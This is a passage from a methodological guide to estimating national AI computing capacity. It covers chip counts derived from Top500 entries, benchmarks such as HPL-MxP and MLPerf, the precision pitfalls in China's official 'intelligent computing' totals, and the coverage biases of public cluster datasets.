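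TOP500 attributed the small increase to the lack of dedicated low-precision accelerators (the list uses "accelerator" for a chip that works alongside the ordinary processors, usually an AI chip). That is right, but LineShine's LX2 processor does contain matrix units. *Extreme-Scale Linear-Scaling Kohn-Sham DFT at 100 Million Atoms* (2026) reports that the LX2 supports 64-, 32- and 16-bit decimals and 8-bit integers. Its matrix units also speed up 64-bit work, so the LX2 gains less from lower precision than an H100 does.

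The 16-bit figure for the LX2 in the table above is an estimate. The chip runs at 60.3 trillion FLOP/s at 64 bits and 120.6 trillion at 32 bits, and another doubling would give 241 trillion at 16 bits. The HPL-MxP result of 7.92 exaFLOP/s across 45,360 chips supports this estimate. It works out to 175 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or 72% of the estimated peak, which is a believable efficiency.

On that estimate, the whole of LineShine peaks at about 10.9 exaFLOP/s at 16 bits. Eagle peaks at 14.2 exaFLOP/s, although its Linpack score is only a quarter of LineShine's. An analyst who used Linpack alone would overstate LineShine's AI capacity relative to Eagle's by a factor of about five.

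LineShine, China's best-known Top500 entry, is weaker at AI than its rank suggests, but this doesn't mean China's AI capacity is small. The list omits at least one Chinese machine that is better suited to AI. That machine, CNIS, is the second Chinese system in *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*. It has 5,632 servers with accelerators that resemble Nvidia's in their balance of 16- and 64-bit speed. The paper describes CNIS as exascale, but it is not among the five exascale systems on the Top500.

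### Count the chips in an entry

The list does not give the number of AI chips, but an estimator can usually calculate it from the number of cores. Pilz and colleagues did this for their dataset and checked the method on machines whose chip counts they already knew. It takes three steps:

1. Subtract the ordinary processor cores from the total. Entries with accelerators usually give the number of accelerator cores separately, which saves the subtraction.
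2. Divide by the number of cores in one AI chip. For Nvidia chips the list counts each large block of circuits (a "streaming multiprocessor") as one core. The main version of the H100 has 132, and the B200 has 148.
3. Multiply the number of chips by the peak speed of one chip at the chosen precision.

TOP500 (2026) lists Eagle with 2,073,600 cores. Of these, 172,800 are CPU cores, and the remaining 1,900,800 are in H100 GPUs. Each H100 counts as 132 cores, so Eagle has 14,400 H100s. Each H100 peaks at 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, which gives a total of 14.2 exaFLOP/s. At 8 bits the total is 28.5 exaFLOP/s, which agrees with the figure from Pilz and colleagues.

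If an entry doesn't separate the two kinds of core, the split can be worked out from the server's design. Each of Eagle's servers has two 48-core processors and eight H100s, which makes 96 + (8 × 132) = 1,152 cores. Dividing Eagle's 2,073,600 cores by 1,152 gives exactly 1,800 servers, and a whole number is a good sign that the assumptions are right. Using 114 cores per chip, the number for a slower version of the H100, gives 16,673.7 chips, which rules out that version.

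The next table applies the method to seven machines. For Fugaku and LineShine, which have no separate AI chips, it shows the processors instead.

| Machine | Cores per server or chip | Chips | Linpack (exaFLOP/s) | 16-bit peak (exaFLOP/s) | 16-bit peak ÷ Linpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan (US) | 252 per chip | 45,000 MI300A | 1.809 | 44.1 | 24 |
| JUPITER Booster (Germany) | 204 per chip | 23,536 GH200 | 1.000 | 23.3 | 23 |
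| Frontier (US) | 944 per server of four AI chips | 38,416 MI250X | 1.353 | 14.7 | 11 |
| Eagle (US) | 1,152 per server of eight AI chips | 14,400 H100 | 0.561 | 14.2 | 25 |
| LineShine (China) | 304 per chip | 45,360 LX2 | 2.198 | about 10.9 | 5 |
| CHIE-4 (Japan) | 1,296 per server of eight AI chips | 4,088 B200 | 0.135 | 9.2 | 68 |
| Fugaku (Japan) | 48 per chip | 158,976 A64FX | 0.442 | 2.1 | 5 |

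CHIE-4 has less than a third of Fugaku's Linpack score but more than four times its 16-bit peak. A ranking of Japanese machines for AI would therefore have to place CHIE-4 above Fugaku, the reverse of their order on the Top500.

The ratios in the last column differ too much for a single multiplier to work. Applying Eagle's ratio of 25 to LineShine would give 55 exaFLOP/s, which is five times too high. Applying it to CHIE-4 would give only 3.4 exaFLOP/s, a little over a third of that machine's real peak.

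Multiplying Rpeak by a ratio from the chip's datasheet is also unreliable. El Capitan's Rpeak is about 63 trillion FLOP/s per chip, roughly half of AMD's figure for the chip's 64-bit matrix units, because the supercomputer's owner seems to have used the speed of the ordinary vector units. Multiplying that Rpeak by 8, the ratio for the MI300A, gives 22.6 exaFLOP/s instead of 44.1.

### Entries that need more care

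Some chips combine an ordinary processor and an AI chip in one package. Nvidia's GH200 has 72 processor cores and 132 AI cores, so dividing a machine's total core count by 204 gives the number of chips. Dividing JUPITER's total by 132 without removing the processor cores would give 36,374 chips, 55% too many. AMD's MI300A combines 24 processor cores with 228 AI cores. The Italian energy company Eni has machines with both combined and separate AMD chips, so its entries need both versions of the method.

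An entry may not name an accelerator, or the chip may not fit the usual categories. Открытые системы reports that 291 of the 500 systems in November 2026 used accelerators. The simplest rule is to count the other 209 as zero, but this gives LineShine no AI capacity at all, even though researchers have used it to train AI models with PyTorch, a standard AI programming library. The LX2 also has the features that Pilz and colleagues look for in an unfamiliar AI chip, apart perhaps from having trained a notable model. It would be better to report such machines on a separate line, with the 16-bit estimate, than to leave them out or treat them as equal to GPUs. (GPUs, or graphics processors, are the type of chip from which most AI chips developed.)

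The core count also covers only the part of a machine used in the test. LineShine's entry implies 45,360 processors, or 22,680 servers with two each, and *CerebroSim* (2026), which describes a brain simulation on the machine, gives the same number. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* describes the full machine as 20,480 servers, about 10% fewer. That work may predate LineShine's completion. Because even careful sources can give different sizes for the same machine, an estimator should record the date of each.

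The gap is much larger for cloud companies. Public estimates collected by Pilz and colleagues put Microsoft's holdings at 475,000 to 855,000 H100s at the end of 2024. Eagle's 14,400 would be 2–3% of that, so even a good figure for Eagle from its core count is almost no help in estimating Microsoft's total.

### What HPL-MxP measures

HPL-MxP, formerly called HPL-AI, is the closest thing to an AI version of the Top500. It must solve a large set of linear equations to the same accuracy as Linpack, but it can do most of the calculations at 16 bits. It gets a rough answer quickly and then corrects it.

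For example, suppose a calculator that keeps only two digits solves 3x = 10 and gets x = 3.3. Multiplying 3.3 by 3 gives 9.9, which is 0.1 short. Solving 3x = 0.1 gives a correction of 0.033, and adding it makes 3.333. The answer now has four digits, although each division used only two.

Dongarra and Luszczek set out the full procedure:

1. The program fills a table with random numbers, scaled so that it can eliminate unknowns without first moving rows around. It may then rescale the numbers to fit a 16-bit format, but this counts towards the time.
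2. It splits the table into two triangular tables, which are much easier to solve. This step, the factorisation, takes about (2/3)n³ operations, as in Linpack, and the precision must be at least 16 bits. On Nvidia chips a program can do the large matrix multiplications with 16-bit inputs while adding up the results at 32 bits.
3. It uses the triangular tables to get an approximate answer.
4. It refines the answer at 64-bit precision with a method called GMRES, using the triangular tables as a guide. A handful of rounds is normally enough. If a run needs more than 50, it is invalid.
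5. It checks the answer with the same error limit as Linpack.

The score is the number of operations Linpack would need for the same problem, divided by the total time. It is closer to the speed a 64-bit machine would need to finish in the same time than to a true count of FLOP/s, because the tested machine does some different operations and does most of them at a lower precision.

The table below gives results from the June 2026 edition. In November the top three had the same scores.

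| Machine | Linpack (exaFLOP/s) | HPL-MxP (exaFLOP/s) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2× |
| Aurora | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5× |
| Frontier | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4× |
| LineShine | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6× |
| CHIE-4 | 0.135 | 3.3 | 24.4× |

Lockwood's technical note *HPL MxP* calls the benchmark problematic. The work of factorisation grows with n³ and that of refinement only with n², so low-precision multiplication takes nearly all the time on a very large problem. Halving the precision roughly doubles the score without improving the answer. Some owners submitted 8-bit runs around the November 2025 supercomputing conference, and the rules then set 16 bits as the minimum. The benchmark also does not swap rows, which reduces traffic between processors, so it strains the network less than Linpack does.

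Lockwood's criticism matters most to scientists who want to know how fast a machine is at accurate work. A test that mostly measures 16-bit matrix speed is close to what is needed for an AI estimate, and its score comes from an actual run. But the test ignores 8- and 4-bit hardware, where the newest chips have gained most. Scores also fall short of the peak by varying amounts. Frontier reached about 78% of the 16-bit peak in the table of chip counts, El Capitan 38% and CHIE-4 36%. Part of the shortfall may be due to tuning, or to runs that used fewer chips than the Linpack entry.

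Few owners submit HPL-MxP scores. Pilz and colleagues say that HPL-MxP and MLPerf both represent AI performance better than Linpack but "have not been widely adopted". Microsoft's Eagle, for example, was not in the HPL-MxP top four, although its 16-bit peak is 14.2 exaFLOP/s and it would outscore LineShine if it reached 56% efficiency. For a national total, HPL-MxP is useful for checking individual machines but can't replace the chip count.

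### What HPCG and MLPerf measure

HPCG also solves equations, but most of the numbers in its table are zero, as they are in many simulations of physical objects where each point affects only its neighbours. The program does very little arithmetic on each number it fetches, so memory speed limits the result. LineShine's processors can together read about 181 million gigabytes per second. Its HPCG score is 22.0 petaFLOP/s, or about one operation for every eight bytes they can read, which is the size of a single 64-bit number.

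According to TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), CHIE-4 is eighth on this test, 13 places higher than on Linpack, because the B200 has very fast memory. Participation is again incomplete. JUPITER has not submitted a result, and Eagle is missing from the top ten even though CHIE-4 qualified with less than a third as many chips. HPCG runs at 64 bits and doesn't measure AI capacity, but it can help identify machines with better memory than their Linpack rank suggests, and memory matters for inference.

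MLPerf is the only one of these tests that uses actual AI models. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs separate versions for training and inference. The training version measures how long a system takes to train a specified model to a set quality. The inference version mainly measures how many requests a system handles per second within a time limit. Both include the effects of memory, network and software, so they are much better than a peak figure for choosing between two systems.

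MLCommons results are less useful for adding up a country's compute. Submission is voluntary, and a company can enter a small part of a cluster or a system set up for the test. Training times cannot be added together across different models or clusters of different sizes. Pilz and colleagues used the results as one of their sources for finding clusters, which is probably their best use in a national estimate. The results can also help show how far a type of chip falls short of its peak performance on real work.

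### Why machines with equal peaks perform differently

A chip count gives only the peak speed. Pilz and colleagues recommend judging hardware by FLOP/s for training but by memory bandwidth, in bytes per second, for inference and for work with long inputs.

The two Chinese chips in the first table show why. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and for each one the chip has to read all the model's weights from memory. A model with 20 billion weights at 8 bits takes up 20 gigabytes. The LX2 can read 4,000 gigabytes per second, so it could produce at most 200 tokens per second for a single user. The accelerator in CNIS reads 1,800 gigabytes per second and could produce at most 90, although its peak 16-bit arithmetic speed is about twice the LX2's. When a chip serves many users at once, it can use each weight several times after reading it, so arithmetic speed becomes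 more important.

The amount of fast memory matters too. The LX2 has only 32 gigabytes of it, while the CNIS accelerator has 64. The LX2 also has a larger, slower memory. *High-Order Spectral Element Methods for Wave Propagation on ARM Multicore CPU* (2026) puts its speed at 120 gigabytes per second for each half of the chip, or 240 in total, which is about 17 times slower than the fast memory. A 60-gigabyte model would therefore have to be split between several LX2s or run very slowly on one.

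Training depends more on the network. When many servers train one model together, they regularly exchange the adjustments they have calculated for its weights. For a model with 10 billion weights at 16 bits, each exchange is about 20 gigabytes per server. One of LineShine's servers can move 200 gigabytes per second, so sending the data takes about 0.1 seconds. On a network a tenth as fast, it takes 1 second. If the arithmetic takes half a second and the chips wait for the exchange to finish, a cluster with the slower network does 40% as much work with identical chips. Engineers reduce the loss by running the exchange and the arithmetic at the same time, but they can rarely remove it.

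Software determines how much of a chip a program uses. *Performance Portable SU(N) Lattice Gauge Theory Simulation with Kokkos* (2026) describes a physics program that runs on LineShine but does not yet use the LX2 chip's matrix units. Those units have about four times the peak speed of the chip's vector units, so the program can reach at most a quarter of the advertised figure. AI software has the same problem on unfamiliar hardware. Nvidia has refined CUDA, the programming system that most AI developers use, for many years, and Pilz and colleagues warn that systems with Chinese AI chips may not reach their theoretical potential without equally mature software. A national total that adds Chinese and Nvidia chips at peak speed should also show them separately, so that readers can make their own adjustment for software.

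## Collect what governments already report about their own compute

Counting chips machine by machine is slow, so an estimator should first check whether the government has published a total. China publishes one several times a year, though readers can easily misunderstand its figures. Other governments may publish only the speed of one public machine, a budget, or the electricity that data centres use.

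An official figure needs a unit, a numerical precision, a date, and a description of what it includes and whether it separates AI hardware from ordinary servers. Announcements often leave out at least one of these, though the same government's other figures sometimes supply the missing detail.

### The OECD's 2022 survey

The survey behind the OECD blueprint, conducted in March and April 2022, is about organisations rather than countries. One question was "Do you/your organisation currently measure how much AI compute you have?" Only 78 of the 118 respondents answered, so the 27% who measured their AI compute were about 21 people and the 31% who did not were about 24.

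Only 20% of the survey's respondents worked in government, while 37% worked in the private sector and 30% in academia, so the 27% is not the share of governments that measured their AI compute. The survey also predates the release of ChatGPT and the building boom that followed, which makes it more useful as a historical record than as evidence about 2026.

### How China counts

Chinese statistics divide computing power into three classes. The *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021) from CAICT, a think tank under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), defines them. General computing power comes from servers with ordinary processors, "intelligent" computing power from GPUs and other chips that speed up AI, and supercomputing power from supercomputers and similar clusters. CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告(2026 年)* (2026), a report on AI computing services,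 still uses these classes.

The intelligent total is the official figure closest to installed AI capacity. But a public supercomputer with AI chips could be counted in either the intelligent or the supercomputing class, so the intelligent total may leave out some of these machines.

The white paper estimated the world's computing power in 2020 at 429 exaFLOP/s, with all three classes converted to 32-bit precision. Of this, 313 was general computing, 107 was "intelligent" (AI) computing and 9 was supercomputing. For the first two classes, CAICT multiplied the number of servers or AI chips shipped in each of the previous six years by their average speed that year, and added up the results. It based the supercomputing figure mainly on the Top500. On this estimate, supercomputers had about 2% of the world's computing power, and AI hardware outside them had about twelve times as much as they did.

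CAICT estimated China's total computing capacity at 135 exaFLOP/s, with intelligent computing making up more than 40%. The estimate excluded Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, as well as personal computers and phones.

MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), which five other government bodies signed, adds the three classes together. It set a target of 300 exaFLOP/s by 2025, 35% of it intelligent computing. Its glossary doesn't state a precision, but the plan probably uses 32 bits. The glossary equates one exaFLOP/s with about five Tianhe-2A supercomputers. The Top500 gives Tianhe-2A a peak of about 0.1 exaFLOP/s at 64 bits, so five of them have about 0.5 exaFLOP/s at 64 bits, or roughly 1 at 32 bits. A glossary from the Beijing Municipal Government makes the same comparison and expresses computing power at 32 bits.

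More recent announcements give the total for intelligent computing on its own. The table below lists the main figures and targets. The mid-2025 figure is from CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告(2025 年)* (2025), a report on how China uses its AI computing centres. The end-2025 figure is from the National Data Administration, as reported in 高's *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (2026). The others are from MIIT, as reported in Xinhua's *China unveils action plan for computing power infrastructure development* (2023) and *赋能千行百业 开启未来新篇* (2026), 周 and 赵's *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (2026), and China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). Chinese sources write "EFLOPS" for exaFLOP/s.

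| Date | ExaFLOP/s | Stated precision | What it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 135 | 32-bit | All three classes, over 40% intelligent | CAICT |
| August 2023 | 197 | None | All computing power | Xinhua |
| Target for 2025 | 300 | None | All three classes, 35% intelligent | MIIT |
| June 2025 | 788 | 16-bit | Intelligent only | CAICT |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 16-bit | Intelligent only | 高 |
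| June 2026 | 2,185 | 16-bit | Intelligent only | Xinhua |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | None | Intelligent only | 周 and 赵 |
| Target for 2030 | 9,800 | None | Intelligent only | China Daily |

The September 2026 figure is almost certainly for 16-bit computation too. MIIT said it was 146% higher than a year earlier, which implies 1,054 exaFLOP/s in September 2025, between the 16-bit totals for June and December 2025.

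These figures do not form a single series. In 2020, intelligent computing made up more than 40% of China's 135 exaFLOP/s, or more than 54 exaFLOP/s. The 2023 plan aimed for 25% of 220 exaFLOP/s by the end of that year, or 55 exaFLOP/s. China's AI capacity almost certainly grew over those three years, so the two figures probably measure different things.

The series may have another break at the end of 2025. The intelligent total grew by 536 exaFLOP/s in the last quarter of that year, but by an average of about 300 per quarter in the first half of 2026. The December figure is the only recent one from the National Data Administration, so a difference in method could explain part of the jump. A burst of new data centres could also explain it. Outside estimates based on chip sales offer a way to check.

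The 2030 target looks cautious. Capacity would have to grow about 37% a year to go from 2,592 to 9,800 exaFLOP/s by the end of 2030, compared with growth of 146% in the year to September 2026.

### Misreading the precision

To convert the June 2026 total into H100-equivalents, divide it by the H100's 16-bit speed without sparsity:

(2,185 × 10¹⁸) ÷ (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.21 million

Xinhua's Chinese-language report gives the precision, but its two-sentence English report, *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026), does not. The next table shows what happens when a reader has to guess it.

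| How the reader takes the 2,185 exaFLOP/s | H100 speed used (trillion FLOP/s) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, without sparsity | 989 | 2.21 million |
| 8-bit, without sparsity | 1,979 | 1.10 million |
| 32-bit or 64-bit | 67 | 32.6 million |

Nvidia rates the H100 at 67 trillion FLOP/s for both ordinary 32-bit work and 64-bit matrix work, so those two mistakes give the same answer, 32.6 million H100-equivalents. That is impossible because it is more than twice the number Epoch AI counted worldwide in January 2026. The 8-bit mistake is more dangerous because its answer, 1.10 million, looks plausible.

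Comparing the official total directly with the Top500 again mixes lower-precision performance with 64-bit performance. The total of 2,185 exaFLOP/s is about 117 times the combined score of the June 2026 list. But 2.21 million H100s would peak at only about 148 exaFLOP/s at 64 bits, or eight times the list's total.

Precision also affects whether China met its 2025 target. The plan implied 105 exaFLOP/s of intelligent computing power, and the official total at the end of 2025 was 1,590, apparently 15 times the target. If the target was set at 32-bit precision, the total must be converted to 32 bits before the two can be compared. Dividing by 2, the usual ratio for chips without special matrix units, gives 795. Dividing by 14.8, the H100's ratio, gives 108, which would only just meet the target. The right divisor depends on the mix of chips, which the official totals do not show.

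A 16-bit figure can still be ambiguous, because manufacturers advertise speeds both with and without sparsity. Comparing the figure with a chip count can show which was used. According to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Japan's public ABCI 3.0 has 6,128 H200s and a stated 16-bit peak of 6.22 exaFLOP/s. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so the chips should total 6.06 exaFLOP/s without sparsity and 12.1 with it. The Japanese figure therefore clearly excludes sparsity. The Chinese totals aren't broken down by chip, so outsiders can't check them this way. If they include sparsity, the 2.21 million should be about 1.1 million.

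A government can avoid part of the problem by labelling each class separately. Shenzhen's computing plan, *深圳市算力基础设施高质量发展行动计划（2024-2025）*, set 2025 targets of 14 exaFLOP/s of general computing power at 32 bits, 25 of intelligent computing power at 16 bits and 2 of supercomputing power at 64 bits. The total of 41 mixes three precisions. An AI estimate should use only the 25, equal to about 25,300 H100s. Treating all 41 as 16-bit AI capacity would give about 41,500.

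### Racks and cards

Official reports also give capacity in racks (the cabinets that hold servers) and accelerator cards (the circuit boards that carry AI chips). These counts are useful for checking a total but can't replace it.

In July 2026 MIIT gave a utilisation figure of 71.4%. CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots* (2026) calls it the "rack utilization rate" of computing facilities. Xinhua's English report dropped the word "rack", which makes it sound as if the country's computers were busy 71.4% of the time. Beijing's glossary defines data-centre utilisation as the number of racks in use divided by the total. A rack of idle AI chips counts as used, and so does a rack of ordinary servers, so multiplying 2,185 by 0.714 would not give the AI capacity in use.

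The English translation of the 2023 plan adds to the confusion by rendering the Chinese term for this rate, 上架率, as "availability rate". The plan calls for closer scrutiny of new projects in areas where the rate is below 50%. This is a sensible use of the figure, because an empty building is a warning sign even if nobody knows how heavily the occupied ones are used.

CAICT's 2025 report gives a better idea of how much work the chips do. It describes large differences in load between AI computing centres, with particular problems at those built by local governments and state-owned companies. CAICT also considers 40–50% of peak speed fairly good for a cluster in training. This percentage is the kind of utilisation used to estimate work delivered.

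By June 2026 China had 52 AI facilities with more than 10,000 cards each, up from 42 at the end of 2025. Together they hold at least 520,000 cards, but these can't be counted as 520,000 H100-equivalents. For example, CAICT lists a China Mobile centre in Harbin among the 10,000-card clusters and gives its capacity as 6.93 exaFLOP/s. If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic and the centre has at least 10,000 cards, they average no more than about 70% of an H100's speed.

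Rack counts can also help show whether reported growth is believable. From June to December 2025, the intelligent computing total doubled while the number of standard racks in use rose 27%, from 10.85 million to 13.73 million. The two figures are compatible, because newer chips give each rack more computing power and AI servers may have replaced ordinary ones. Still, when the total grows much faster than the number of racks, it is worth checking against chip deliveries.

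### Local totals

Provinces and cities publish their own figures, which can help show where a country's compute is. According to the Jiangsu Provincial Government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026), the province had 284 data centres in operation at the end of 2025, with a total capacity of 88.29 exaFLOP/s, including 65.51 exaFLOP/s of intelligent computing. If the intelligent computing figure is for 16-bit precision, Jiangsu had about 4% of the national total for that category.

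Adding local figures together is risky because each office counts in its own way. CAICT's 2025 report puts several side by side:

- Beijing had more than 33 exaFLOP/s of intelligent capacity after adding 8.62 of computing power in 2024.
- Shanghai had reached 100 by July 2025.
- Shenzhen had more than 62 in March 2025, including centres still under construction.
- The eight national computing hubs had 215.5 in early 2025, of which 80.8% was intelligent.

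The figures come from four bodies, and CAICT gives no precision for any of them. The hubs are regions, so the hub total may include some of the local capacity. Shenzhen's figure is two and a half times its 2025 target of 25, but it includes unfinished centres, so it doesn't show whether the city had met the target.

Some cities also run platforms that let customers rent capacity from many centres. Wuxi's platform had 3.555 exaFLOP/s, of which 0.524 was outside the city. Shanghai's had more than 18 exaFLOP/s and included centres in Changsha and Karamay, the latter over 3,000 kilometres away. If Shanghai counted everything on its platform and Changsha counted everything on its territory, the same chips would appear in both totals.

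### What a government can find out

A government can see records that outsiders can't. When it buys a machine, the contract usually gives the chip model, the number of chips and the delivery date, which is enough to calculate peak speed at any precision. If it subsidises a private cluster, it can ask for the same details as a condition of the funding. These records may be scattered across ministries and universities, but the government can collect them without a new law.

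Grid connections help to find private sites. A data centre has to request power before it opens, so the network operator already knows its address and maximum load. At the 1.5 kilowatts per chip that Colossus needed, a 30-megawatt connection could supply about 20,000 H100s. This is only an upper limit, since the site may house ordinary servers or use a fraction of its connection, but it can rule out a large cluster where the connection is small.

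Compulsory returns and inspections can cover owners who would decline to submit their systems to the Top500. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展 2026 年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026), a notice on industrial energy inspections, covers computing facilities with more than 800 standard racks. The inspections concern energy efficiency, but they give the city a list of large sites and a reason to visit them. Officials could use the same visits to build an AI compute register if they also recorded the model and number of AI chips. The 800-rack threshold would leave out smaller clusters, which can make up much of the capacity that universities use.

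China is building something closer to a register. *算力互联互通行动计划*, a national plan for connecting computing facilities, calls for national, regional and industry platforms by 2026 that collect standard identifiers for public computing resources. In September 2026, China Daily reported that MIIT had announced coordinated monitoring of computing power nationwide. This could make future totals more reliable than estimates based on shipments. But the plan covers computing that companies offer to others, so the platforms might omit clusters that companies keep for their own models.

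### Why official figures still fall short

Companies have the same reasons to withhold chip counts from a ministry as from the Top500. A law can make them report, but governments usually have to promise confidentiality in return and publish only totals. In a small country with one or two large clusters, even a total could reveal a company's capacity. A government may also prefer not to disclose which chips it has obtained if another country is trying to restrict its access to them.

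Definitions are a harder problem because officials filling in a form may interpret it differently without noticing. One may report the compute their country owns, while another reports the compute their country can use. The OECD adds that international supercomputing projects make it hard to assign a shared machine to one country.

Governments also tend to announce capacity early. China Daily gives the "contracted scale" of China Mobile's AI data centres as more than 7 gigawatts, which is not the same as 7 gigawatts of running equipment. Singapore's government has committed S$270 million to expand its National Supercomputing Centre and related training, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*. This budget can't be converted into a number of chips without knowing what the centre will buy, when, and how much of the money is for training staff.

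Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) repeats the National Data Administration's claim to second place. The ranking may well be right, but it depends on estimates for other countries, many of which have no official total.

Governments would help most by publishing how many AI chips of each model were running on a given date, with planned chips listed separately. Readers could then calculate total compute at whatever precision they need. For individual sites, the OECD's list of possible indicators also includes power consumption, ownership, users' affiliations, and the share of available supply that goes to AI. If companies object to publishing chip models, a ministry could protect the details of each site by releasing only total compute at both 16 and 8 bits, without sparsity.

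## Count AI clusters and data centres one by one

An official total rarely identifies the sites behind it, so outsiders can't check it or break it down by owner. A list of individual clusters makes both possible. Pilz and colleagues compiled one from public reports, covering systems up to March 2025. Epoch AI has since built another from satellite images and permits. Both lists miss more than half of the world's AI hardware, so anyone using them to estimate capacity has to judge which results are reliable despite the gaps.

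### From web searches to 470 systems

Pilz and colleagues searched Google for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster", covering January 2019 to March 2025 in 12-day windows. Short windows help keep recent news from crowding out older announcements. They also searched country by country, with phrases such as "Albania AI supercomputer". A language model extracted names and chip counts from more than 20,000 web pages, producing about 2,500 possible systems, which the researchers then checked by hand.

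They added machines from the Top500, MLCommons results, newsletters and Epoch AI's records of notable AI models. Two analysts who read Chinese searched separately for systems in China and Hong Kong. An Epoch AI employee gave more than 500 entries a second check, mainly Chinese systems, outliers and systems that were very large for their time.

Each system had to use AI chips and pass the 1% threshold, but some cases were borderline. China's OceanLight has about 108,000 processors that mainly serve as CPUs. The researchers included it because the processors support 16-bit arithmetic and the machine was among the ten fastest AI systems of its time.

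The dataset had 825 records, but the analysis used only 470 of them:

| Records | Number |
|---|---|
| Collected | 825 |
| Below the performance threshold | −85 |
| Unsuitable for other reasons, such as chips that did not qualify | −14 |
| Possible duplicates | −92 |
| Not clearly one cluster | −36 |
| Existence less than "likely" | −15 |
| Planned, not running in March 2025 | −113 |
| **Used in the analysis** | **470** |

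Adding up every row in a dataset like this will count some machines twice and include others that don't exist yet. Filtering out those rows can also remove real systems. Pilz and colleagues marked a record as a possible duplicate if they thought the chance was more than 25%, so some of the 92 possible duplicates were probably separate clusters.

### Country and ownership shares

In March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the recorded 16-bit performance and China about 15%. Companies owned about 80%, up from less than 40% in 2019, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. The rest had mixed ownership. The performance of the leading company systems had grown by a factor of 2.7 a year, compared with 1.9 for the leading public ones. El Capitan, the largest known public system, had 22% of the performance of xAI's Colossus.

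The true company share is probably higher than the dataset shows, because public owners publish much more about their machines. If the dataset covered public machines twice as well as private ones, the real public share would be about 8%, not 15%. The shift towards companies is therefore one of the dataset's most reliable results.

The country totals need more care because Pilz and colleagues give each one in two units, and the two figures for China seem inconsistent. The table below compares each published number of H100-equivalents with the 16-bit total divided by the H100's 16-bit speed.

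| Place | 16-bit total (exaFLOP/s) | H100-equivalents at 16 bits | H100-equivalents as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 910 | 920,000 | 850,000 |
| China | 190 | 192,000 | 110,000 |
| European Union | 56 | 57,000 | 50,000 |

The published conversion divides a system's speed at the lowest precision its chips support (32, 16 or 8 bits) by the H100's 8-bit speed. Compared with using 16-bit speed for both, this halves the score of any chip without a faster 8-bit mode. Nvidia's V100, for example, equals 0.13 of an H100 at 16 bits but only 0.06 under this conversion.

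Both Chinese figures could be right if about 85% of the recorded performance came from systems without a known 8-bit speed. That is plausible, since Chinese announcements often give one total speed without naming the chip or the precision. China's share is 15% at 16 bits but would be nearer 10% in the published H100-equivalents. The paper also puts the US total at almost nine times China's, but the ratio is 4.8 at 16 bits and 7.7 in the published H100-equivalents. A report that quotes the 15% share should use the 16-bit totals with it.

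### Are the shares representative?

Pilz and colleagues estimate that they recorded only 10–20% of the AI supercomputer performance that met their definition, but they believe the distribution between countries is broadly representative. That depends on whether they covered each country about equally well.

Coverage varies between companies and chips. The dataset included 43% of the H100s that Meta reportedly owned at the end of 2024, 3% of ByteDance's comparable Nvidia chips, and none of Apple's or Tencent's. It covered 20–37% of all H100s and H200s but less than 4% of Google's TPUs. Missing TPUs mostly lower the US total, while missing H20s lower China's. Public estimates put H20 production at about a million chips. At one-seventh of an H100 each, they would equal about 143,000 H100s, more than the published Chinese total. These errors partly cancel out, although the sample wasn't designed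 to make them do so.

For China, the researchers compared their total with an estimate of national 16-bit performance by the market research firm IDC. Their total was 14% of IDC's figure in 2020, 10% in 2023 and 20% in 2024. The researchers found no comparable total for the United States, so their estimate of US coverage relies on chip production and company holdings.

Unequal coverage could distort the national shares. If the dataset recorded 10% of US performance, 20% of Chinese performance and 15% of everyone else's, the true shares would be about 84% for the United States and 9% for China. With the US and Chinese coverage rates swapped, they would be about 63% and 26%. All these rates are within the range that Pilz and colleagues give for the dataset as a whole. The United States has a clear majority in both cases, but China's share could be from about a tenth to a quarter.

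The dataset is even less reliable for measuring changes over time. Its coverage doubled during 2024, so China's recorded performance grew 3.5-fold while IDC's total grew 1.7-fold. China's share also appeared to reach about 40% in early 2022 before falling, but Pilz and colleagues say they are unsure whether that was real.

Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* used a later version of the same data and put the US share of 16-bit performance at 77.6% and China's at 10.8%. This is weak support because the site is anonymous and its source isn't independent.

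Pilz and colleagues suggest that true national totals are 5 to 10 times the recorded ones. For China, that would mean 950 to 1,900 exaFLOP/s in March 2025. The official Chinese total was only 788 exaFLOP/s three months later, so either the official figure was too low or the dataset covered about a quarter of China's capacity. The multiplier is close to useless for a small country. If the dataset includes the country's one large cluster, multiplying by five adds four that don't exist, and if the dataset misses that cluster, the estimate is zero.

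The totals have also gone out of date quickly. World AI capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that pace, a total from March 2025 would be only about an eighth of the actual figure by December 2026. The shares may have changed less, but only a newer survey can show that.

### Find data centres from satellite images and permits

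A data centre that uses as much power as a city is hard to hide, even if its owner doesn't publish a chip count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced an open database that relies on this visibility. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also treats satellite images as a form of independent verification, and uses them to examine Colossus and a data centre in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates.

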